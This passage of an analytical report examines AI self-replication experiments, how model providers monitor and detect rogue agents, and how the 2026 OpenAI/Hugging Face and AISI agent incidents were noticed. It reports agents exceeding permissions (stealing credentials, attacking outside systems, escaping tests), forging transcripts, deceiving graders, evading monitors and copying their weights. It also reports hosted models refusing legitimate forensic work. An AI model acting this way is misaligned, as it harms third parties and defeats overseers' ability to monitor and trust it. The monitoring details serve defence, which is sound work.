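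However, Opus 4.6 did not copy itself in any of its successful runs. Hosted models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the largest of the four Qwen models, whose files were already on the starting machine. Qwen3.6-27B therefore had the highest rate of copying its own model, 33%, although it has the fewest parameters of the four.

### Copies that made further copies

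Palisade also tested whether a copy could copy itself in turn. The researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful run and started an attack on a second target from that state, then repeated this for a third. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, again leaving out refusals. Each stage began from a saved success, so no single run had to get through all three. Multiplying the rates suggests that about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed at every stage.

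In a separate experiment, an agent completed a chain without these restarts. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it and its copies spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. No person intervened until the researchers ended the experiment after the third copy. Air and colleagues describe one such chain and give no failure rate, so the experiment shows that an agent can complete a chain but not how often it would.

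### What the researchers arranged in advance

The targets were web applications Palisade built to be vulnerable. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add. Exploiting the flaw led to credentials for an account with full control of the machine. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely store such credentials in that way.

The researchers named the target in the prompt, and for the chain across continents they had already set up each machine to reach the next. Every target had suitable processors and enough disk space for the model, which is about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model. Agents could run commands without human approval. For the Qwen models, the prompt called for one agent to break in and a second to do the copying, so that neither filled its context window.

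Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have the right processors and that an agent can break into, but they did not test this. Their results are therefore much better evidence about copying than about hacking, and the real intrusions of 2026 are a better guide to hacking. The results also don't show whether copies could pay for themselves and stay hidden.

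Explicitly telling the agent to replicate is less of a problem. It is a sensible way to test whether an agent can copy itself, as long as nobody mistakes obedience for a wish to replicate.

Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, removed even more obstacles in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026). They tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the machines required no log-in and that GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server, because the imitated devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 instead installed a model with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial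 news site.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objects that these experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. He seems to be right, since the model doing the work spread a different model and the machines were open to anyone. The study is more useful as a test of installation, the stage at which many of Palisade's runs failed. A model with only 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when they have to combine the steps.

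### How the odds compound

Suppose replication has four stages and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If success at one stage does not affect the chance of success at the next, the agent would complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To complete all four 80% of the time, it would have to succeed at each stage about 95% of the time.

The stages may well not be independent. An easy machine can make every stage easier, so successes tend to fall in the same runs. An agent that scores 80% on each of four separate tests could complete all four stages in anywhere between 20% and 80% of runs. The rate would be 80% if all the failures fell in the same fifth of runs, and 20% if each stage failed in a different fifth. It could fall below 20% if a stage is harder in the middle of a real attempt than on a clean machine.

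Testing the whole job in one run avoids this problem, because researchers can calculate each stage's success rate from just the runs that reached it. Multiplying these rates gives the overall success rate, even if the stages aren't independent. In Palisade's test, Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 86% of runs, started the model in 81% of the runs where it had copied them, and got an answer in 23% of the runs where it had started the model, which gives the 16% in the table.

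Retries can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 41% chance of completing the job has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts, and a 93% chance in five. If it can instead repeat any failed stage once, its chance at each stage rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing all four in a single run rises to 85%. Each replication in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent might make about ten attempts in a night. Even with a 9% success rate, ten attempts would give it roughly a 60% chance of making at least one copy.

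These calculations assume that failures are random. If a machine has too little memory for the model, every attempt on it will fail, although another machine might work. Agents can also learn from failure. In Anthropic's study, passing notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate of installation from 45% to as much as 84%, 华尔街见闻 reports. But each attempt gives the machine's owner another chance to notice, and an agent can't retry with a revoked credential.

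### Ability and inclination

The tests are good evidence that an agent running on an open-weight model can put a working copy of itself on a poorly defended machine with suitable hardware if somebody tells it to. They don't show how often it would succeed against a defended company. No published test has shown a leading hosted model stealing its own weights from its provider's data centre and running them elsewhere.

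They provide even less evidence about whether an agent would try to copy itself without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this with 21 models, without instructing the agents to replicate. In one scenario, each agent had to keep an online service running smoothly when too many requests came in. In another, it had to keep the service available while an automated process shut down parts of it. More than half of the models made more copies than they needed under such pressure.

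This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the "copies" were mostly extra instances of the service in a cluster that the agents had permission to manage. Adding instances is a normal response to heavy demand. In the second scenario, the researchers counted setting up a separate deployment to escape the shutdowns as completing the task. The agents were at least partly following their instructions.

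The results also changed sharply with the scenario, so a single score for a model's inclination to replicate would mean very little. Under heavy demand, Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. When the service was under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many in nine of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none.

One variation comes closer to testing whether models will copy themselves by unauthorised means. Zhang and colleagues told four of the models not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%. According to the published figures, Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, although the researchers write that the Claude models complied perfectly.

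Agents have also tried to copy themselves in more contrived conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that preparation, the rate was 0.5%. This suggests that a threat to a model's values can prompt an attempt, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent on an ordinary job would make one.

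In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring, because most test tasks probably give an agent little reason to copy itself. The agents in the summer's incidents mostly took whatever seemed likely to help them pass a test, and moving a hundred gigabytes of weights to another machine seldom helps with that. Copying itself might help an agent that expected to be shut down before finishing a long task, but nobody has published a good measurement of what today's strongest models would do in that position.

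A criminal can tell an agent to replicate even if the agent has no inclination to do so. The experts Live Science interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were therefore more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own.

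## What a provider can see, and how it recognises such an agent

An agent that steals a key, rents a server or copies itself to another machine leaves traces with several companies, but each company sees only some of them. The model's provider might see a line in the model's reasoning about someone else's key, the cloud company might see a jump in spending, and an online platform might see a log-in from an unfamiliar address. Most of these traces also have innocent explanations, so a provider has to combine weak signals, and do so efficiently enough to cover millions of sessions.

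### What the model's provider sees

The company that runs the model sees the paying account, the text passing in both directions (including tool calls and their results), how fast requests arrive, and which network addresses they come from. It may also be able to read the model's chain of thought, if its systems and privacy commitments allow.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that monitoring actions alone would expose many highly destructive acts but is less reliable for subtle misconduct, such as doing a task badly on purpose. Theft of access is usually easier to detect from actions, because an agent has to act to use a stolen password. The reasoning is more useful for working out whether the agent thought it had permission.

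That reasoning is becoming less informative. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating material than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, but it warns that if the trend continues in future models, it would soon be much less confident in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

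Agents can also tamper with the record of their actions. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR's investigators found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the July transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Whichever account is more complete, a monitor should work from a record the agent can't edit.

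Providers can also check conversations for signs that a model failed its user. OpenAI has used reasoning models to find subtle signs of this, even when the user hadn't noticed the failure. This helps less when an agent takes something from a third party, because the user may be happy with the result.

The model's provider can't see what people agreed outside the conversation. If an agent uses a key from a settings file, the conversation may not show whether the engineer using the agent owns that key or even knows it exists.

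### What cloud companies and platforms see

A cloud company knows who opened an account, how they pay, which machines they start and where their traffic goes. It can notice when a customer who has only run a small website starts a dozen graphics processors, or when a server begins contacting thousands of addresses. But it usually doesn't read the files or memory on customers' machines, and encryption hides the contents of most traffic. It can see that a server is exchanging data with a model's API without knowing what the model has been asked to do.

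An online platform sees log-ins, token use and everything users publish. It can look for one source using tokens belonging to many unrelated people, as might have happened when an OpenAI agent checked 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in one morning. It can also inspect uploaded code, which works whether a person or an agent wrote it. A platform can rarely tell why a visitor is doing something, or what that visitor is doing on other sites.

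| Signal | Who sees it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a key that its instructions never mentioned | Model provider | The key belongs to the user, who expects the agent to use it |
| Spending many times higher than usual | Model provider, cloud company | A product launch or a large test |
| New graphics processors on an account that never needed them | Cloud company | The customer has started training its own model |
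| A server contacting thousands of addresses | Cloud company | An authorised security test, or a faulty program |
| One source using many people's tokens | Platform | A service that acts for many users with their consent |
| An account active at all hours from several places | Platform | A team sharing an account for automated jobs |

None of these signals would justify much by itself, but two together are stronger evidence, especially if one company can see both. If a customer's spending jumps and the new requests are for hacking help, which the customer has never sought before, a stolen key explains this much better than a product launch does.

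### How layered detection works

OpenAI uses separate monitors for misuse and misalignment. The misuse monitor looks for dangerous content, including advanced hacking, and the misalignment monitor compares what an agent does with what its user asked for. A provider needs both because an agent that obeys a criminal is doing what its user asked, and an agent may also steal a password to finish a spreadsheet for a user who asked for nothing harmful.

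Suppose the web shop's agent has found a stranger's key on the web and is about to use it. The first check has to run on all traffic, so it must use very little computing power. One option is a probe, a small formula applied to the model's activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Anthropic found that simple probes caught harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, though it wanted more tests against attackers who adapt. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's system applies such classifiers to every token, or small piece of text, that the model produces.

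A probe might give a high score when the shop's agent picks up the key, but it might give the same score if the engineer had told the agent to use her own key. So the provider passes the exchange to a larger model, which reads the conversation around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a system of this kind, in which light classifiers screen everything and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The classifiers judge each reply in the context of the whole conversation, because the previous generation examined replies in isolation and missed some attacks. In the shop's case, the context makes the problem fairly clear, because the engineer asked for a repair to the postage calculation and the key came from a stranger's public file.

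OpenAI's misuse monitor divides the work in a similar way. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns a sensitive subject, and a model trained to reason about safety then decides whether the reply breaks the rules. For some higher-risk uses, a probe can pause a reply partway through while the second check runs.

A provider can also look beyond a single exchange. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. SecurityWeek reports that the automated investigators examine an agent's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards.

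Anthropic has published a different method for finding patterns across many interactions. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can spot activity that looks harmless in any single interaction. When Anthropic used this to monitor agents that operate a computer, the method flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm nobody had listed in advance. This makes it useful for monitoring agents that take unexpected routes to a goal.

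Once the shop's agent switches to the stranger's key, its requests arrive under the stranger's name. But a program that calls a model often resends the conversation so far with each request. If the same provider issued both keys, it could link the two accounts by noticing the same half-finished postage repair in both. If different companies issued them, each sees only the requests made with its own key.

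Human review comes last because it is slow and expensive, even when AI agents do most of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators of the July incident had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Their $400,000 of credits comes to roughly $300 per transcript, and reviewing 10 million sessions at that rate would cost about $3 billion. Most sessions are far shorter, but no provider could afford to investigate every customer this way.

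### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions in a week, and 10 of them involve the kind of agent it is looking for. Its first filter flags 99% of the real cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions (its false-positive rate). A second check, whose errors are independent of the first filter's, has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Real cases | Innocent sessions | Share that are real |
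|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first filter | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | about 9 | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |

The first filter is very accurate by ordinary standards, yet 999 of every 1,000 alerts it raises are false. Innocent sessions are so much more common than malicious ones that even a tiny error rate produces thousands of mistakes. If a person needed an hour to review each alert, the first filter alone would create about five years of work every week. The second check would cut this to under three weeks, which a small team could manage.

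Even after both checks, a provider that automatically closed every flagged account would stop nine agents and miss one, while cutting off about 100 innocent sessions. Human reviewers can correct most of these mistakes, but they would have to read the work of about 100 innocent people to do so.

The example depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If authorised security tests set off both, the second check might wrongly confirm 20% of the innocent sessions it receives rather than 1%, leaving about 2,000 of them alongside the nine real cases. Similarly, OpenAI keeps the training that makes its model refuse dangerous biology requests separate from the classifiers that look for them, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

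Linking sessions can improve the odds of detection. If all ten sessions belong to one criminal's campaign, the provider needs to catch only one to start finding the rest. If it had an independent 89% chance of catching each session, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But the sessions might resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss them all.

In a published test, OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at that level, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the user had asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the service's settings and used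 it to read Slack messages without asking.

Serious flags roughly halved between the two models, but flags for credential searching became more frequent. That increase is worrying for anyone concerned about stolen keys, though OpenAI doesn't say in its published results how many of those searches would have harmed anybody.

At Astra's rate, 10 million sessions would produce about 6,300 serious flags, many of which may be justified. Less serious flags, at levels 1 and 2, came up in 13.6% of tasks, so there would be nearly 1.4 million of them, too many for a provider to have people read.

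Level 4, the top level, is for an action that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, which is close to what earlier sections called a side goal. OpenAI says the monitor has only ever assigned this level in false positives or artificial tests. Such plans may be very rare, but OpenAI also has no real examples with which to measure how often the monitor would miss one. If every level 4 alert that looks genuine turns out to be false, reviewers may start to expect false alarms, much as METR's staff got used to strange errors before the theft of its key.

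### OpenAI's tests after the break-in

After the July incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught its agents. One safeguard is auto-review, a mode in its coding product Codex. When an agent requests an action that needs elevated permissions, a second model reviews the request and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

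This is a good result for detecting an agent, because a single flagged action can be enough to alert someone. It is less reassuring for preventing harm, since a missed action might be the one that gets the agent in. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or what share of actions the reviewer missed. It also gives no false-positive rate for this test, which matters because a reviewer that flagged every action would have done even better but would be unusable.

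OpenAI also says that its misuse safeguards would have flagged the high-risk answers that models give on ExploitGym. This is credible, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so an agent doing what it had been told would also trigger the safeguards. Flagging those answers doesn't show that the safeguards can distinguish an assigned attack from an attack on Hugging Face.

The customers' software and standing instructions cut attacks outside the task to less than 1% of the rate under OpenAI's lighter research instructions. With fewer real attacks to detect, a larger share of the filters' alarms would be false. If instructions cut the real cases in the earlier example from ten a week to one every ten weeks, and the filters stayed the same, there would be over 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

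Some outside evidence suggests that instructions matter this much. AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Those two runs show that a clear rule isn't enough on its own. AISI cautions that Astra may have known it was in a simulation.

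OpenAI ran its tests on its own systems after the fact, and replaying old runs can't show how an agent would have responded to being blocked. An agent that persists for days might have given up or tried something the reviewer wouldn't recognise. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement, which Henry quotes, that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

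Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that testers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the company's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to everything Astra does with tools inside the company, including during training runs and evaluations. The monitoring alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI has added a similar system for customers' agents, but acknowledges that harm can occur before that system intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step.

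### Authorised security work

Companies pay security testers to scan their networks, break in and collect credentials. The requests these testers send to a model can look the same as a criminal's, and the model's provider hasn't seen the contract that permits the testers' work. A monitor strict enough to stop the criminal will also hinder people who fix software.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that its classifiers block in case they are dangerous. A wider margin offers more protection but causes more false alarms. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models.

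A provider can also check the customer as well as the request. OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals relaxes some restrictions but keeps monitoring on. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved showing a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% under vetted access. For authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

Those large differences suggest that vetting gives legitimate testers much more useful help without offering it to everyone. They also make a vetted customer's credentials more attractive to steal. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they get this access, which seems essential because a model provider that trusts a customer's identity needs to be fairly sure that the customer is the one using the account.

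### Jobs spread over many accounts

A criminal's campaign may involve many sessions, each of which may look like ordinary programming, so providers also assess the account as a whole. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can act against the entire account. OpenAI runs a deeper automated review of accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, and in some cases a person reviews them too.

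A company that builds an app on OpenAI's API may serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one person without restricting the others.

Monitoring also depends on which product the requests come through. Some of OpenAI's interfaces don't link separate requests to one conversation. On those, OpenAI's misalignment monitor can still raise an alert about a single request, but it can't reconstruct the agent's full run or pause it automatically.

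If a campaign uses several companies' services, no provider can connect all of it alone. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking by suspected state-sponsored groups and by criminals seeking money. These cases show that providers can find organised misuse, but not how much goes unnoticed, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

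### Privacy

Businesses that don't want a model provider to store their data, such as some banks and hospitals, can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. The provider can still check each request as it passes through, but it can't go back later to compare a week of requests, or let a person read the conversation behind an alert. OpenAI says it keeps its zero-retention commitments when it monitors customers' agents for misalignment, and that as a result it can't always explain in detail why it stopped one.

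Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic and more than 100 customers developed a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The system entered public beta in November and can help spot misuse spread across many requests, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (2026) explains that the customer's own staff investigate the alerts.

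This arrangement works fairly well when a key is stolen, because the customer can tell better than Anthropic which requests came from its own staff. It works less well if the person misusing the model is employed by the customer and can influence the investigation. It also depends on the customer having people with the time and knowledge to follow up alerts. METR, which studies AI agents, took three weeks to stop the theft of its credits despite warning signs in its own systems.

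## How the 2026 incidents were noticed

OpenAI also missed warnings from its own systems. Its staff saw agents misusing the company's package server more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and a security alert a month later concerned the same server. Yet OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had locked them out and announced the attack. Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed the agents much faster, though both times the agents had already been active for days.

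| | What raised the alarm | Who worked out what it meant | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | An alert on 19 July about unusual account activity in its research systems | OpenAI's responders, after comparing notes with Hugging Face on 20 July | Nine days from the first entry to Hugging Face's production systems |
| **Hugging Face** | A language model that sorts security signals | Its security team, using AI agents to read the logs | Under two and a half days from the first entry to the lockout |
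| **AISI** | Unusual outbound traffic on 28 July | The team running the test | About three days from the first bad behaviour, then an hour to stop every run |

These delays are not strictly comparable, because AISI had 122 runs to check, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder it could not identify.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not reported taking any action in response. On 11 June, the company began training a new "highly persistent" model, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). That model, which seems to be the one that later drove the attack, could use the server during training and read what earlier agents had left there. If OpenAI had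 closed the route in the roughly 16 days before training began, the new model could not have practised using it.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the responders seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

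OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. My guess is that hacking is easy to excuse during a hacking test. Scanning would worry almost any company, but less so once staff learn that it comes from agents they told to attack things.

The agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server's maker about the flaw. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. OpenAI had repaired the server but had not addressed the agents' habit of looking for flaws. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again just after midnight.

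OpenAI's chronology lists no further alert until 19 July, a gap that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. The 19 July alert, at 12:03 UTC, concerned other agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read the 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine that the package server ran on.

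OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link between their incidents by talking to each other. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had been in touch on 17 July, but only because OpenAI, as a customer, wanted to know whether its data was safe. If they had compared technical evidence that day, they might have found the link three days sooner.

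OpenAI made the connection 55 days after the sighting in May, 23 days after the June alert, and nine days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the attack itself, which apparently set off no alarm at OpenAI, but the company did detect the activity in May and June. In June, its responders understood much of what was happening but misjudged how serious it was. In July, their findings did not reach the people who needed them before testing resumed.

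Better monitors would have helped only with the attack. The earlier mistakes needed rules about who must be told of such behaviour and when a run must stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The events of early July looked to a security engineer like a software flaw with a patch, while an alignment researcher might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone kept helping each other break out.

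### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

A large platform produces far more security signals than its staff can read. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate the signals that look real from the daily noise, and it says that connecting several of these signals exposed the break-in. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, says the agents' early probing produced low-confidence signals, none of which met the threshold for escalation on its own.

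The sorting was slower than it should have been. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security layers produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised the alert's priority high enough. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators later recovered. The last action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. Hugging Face also had trouble interpreting and escalating its signals, but the delay lasted days rather than weeks.

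Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems as traps. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so a single attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. Traps should work well against agents that collect and test every credential they find, because they cannot easily tell a fake one from a real one. OpenAI is adding similar traps to its research systems.

Once Hugging Face knew about the intruder, its team tried to find out what it had done. They recovered some of the agents' logs from the rented container the agents had used as a base and matched them against the platform's records, according to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions had failed and led nowhere. But the team could not know which ones to ignore without examining them, and a person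 spending a minute on each would have needed more than seven working weeks.

Hugging Face used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days. The records were hard to read because the intruder had encrypted much of its material. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team eventually recovered.

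### When hosted models refuse to help the victim

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable. The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini quotes the company as saying that the models "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) includes the investigation with GLM-5.2 in its technical account of the attack.

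OpenAI had switched off its filters for the attacking agents, while the victim, Hugging Face, had to work with Anthropic's filters on. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was behind the attack, but it pointed out that no usage policy had constrained the attacker.

A filter that checks only the request could hardly have done much better, because requests from incident responders and authorised testers can look the same as a criminal's. A criminal can also claim, as a responder would, to be investigating a break-in. Mythos 5 invented people to get its code approved, so an agent might well invent a security team to get past a refusal.

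A provider could look at what the session is able to do, since an agent that reads saved logs and writes a report is less dangerous than one that sends commands to outside machines. This would help with the simplest forensic work, such as putting events in order. It would not settle the harder cases, because someone could take an explanation of a working attack from a harmless-looking session and use it elsewhere.

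Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures", and that seems right. A filter that accepted any plausible story would probably help many more criminals than responders. A provider that has to judge a stranger's request during an attack is in much the same position as a help desk with an urgent caller. It is better to verify responders before an emergency, as OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals does.

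Lee doubts that special permission is enough. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he writes, and Hugging Face likewise advises companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure. This is good advice for companies that can follow it, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was about as well placed to do so as any victim could be. The web shop would struggle to find the hardware, let alone someone to run the investigation, so it would still depend on a provider or a hired security firm.

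Attackers can use GLM-5.2 on the same terms as defenders. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, it spread a smaller model across eight cloud machines. If hosted models refuse too much defensive work, their providers lose defenders as customers, while attackers still have a capable alternative.

### An alarm and an hour's work at AISI

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity, and they soon found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models, then spent the following days working out what else had happened.

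AISI stopped its runs before it fully understood what was happening. OpenAI's staff already understood quite a lot on 27 June but let their runs continue. AISI's decision was easier, though, because a proposal to put harmful code into a stranger's project is plainly outside a test, while scanning an internal network is more ambiguous. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier, which probably made AISI's staff quicker to suspect serious misbehaviour. Even so, AISI had not restricted internet access for runs that started four days after the disclosure. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved.

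Nobody at AISI noticed anything for about three days before the fast response. Its general security monitoring then detected traffic taking an unusual route, but not the false identities or the pressure on the maintainer. An agent that carried out the same deception over ordinary connections might have continued for longer, because AISI had allowed it to use the internet. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test.

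Demir, the student who spotted the malicious code, posted his warning while the agent was still running, but he would have found nothing in the exchange to suggest contacting AISI. Hugging Face similarly didn't know whose agents were responsible when it announced its break-in. In both cases, an outsider noticed the attack before the people running the agents did, but could not switch the agents off.

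### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have worked?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It is easy to believe that the monitoring would have paged the team. Agents reached the internet about three days before they first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems, and more than 50 of them were trading messages by the evening of 8 July. OpenAI describes the agents as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the grader. A competent monitor should have noticed some of this within two days.

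The claim still benefits from hindsight; OpenAI says that knowing about the incident helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour in old runs. A monitor that finds a known attack in a recording may do less well against a new one. The claim also doesn't include a count of false alarms.

A page would also have been useless if the recipient had given the same advice as on 27 June. OpenAI's new procedures address this more directly than the monitor does. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

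Under the new procedure, the responders in June would have had no grounds for letting the run continue, provided the alert counted as severe enough, because they knew that the activity was real. Acting within an hour would also have been fast enough on 19 July, when the agents read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. At Hugging Face, the agents took most of 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several clusters.

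Whether the rules last will depend on how often they stop legitimate research. If most pauses are false alarms, staff will be tempted to downgrade alerts or dismiss them too quickly. So OpenAI's claim seems credible about detection, but whether it holds for prevention depends on people following a rule they did not have in July.

### Records that agents had altered

Investigators could not assume that the agents' own records were accurate. Wijk and colleagues found small forgeries in some transcripts, which made the record show a different action from the one the agent had taken. OpenAI said that its monitors' logs were unaffected, which is consistent with this finding if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the agents altered.

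OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers, but a forged entry misleads an investigator even if the agent didn't intend it to. It could also mislead the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used to read most of the transcripts.

Other records were misleading but not forged. Lee says Hugging Face's responders had to work through events full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. They could not reliably tell the test code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Misleading records can still help responders recognize an AI-driven attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists invented log entries as one sign, along with repeated actions and many actions at once.

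Hugging Face could answer some important questions using evidence that did not come from the agents. Network records showed that nobody had copied the bulk of an internal database, noze reports, and Hugging Face compared its published software with the expected fingerprints. Such records are only as trustworthy as the system that stores them, and the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July had obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool.

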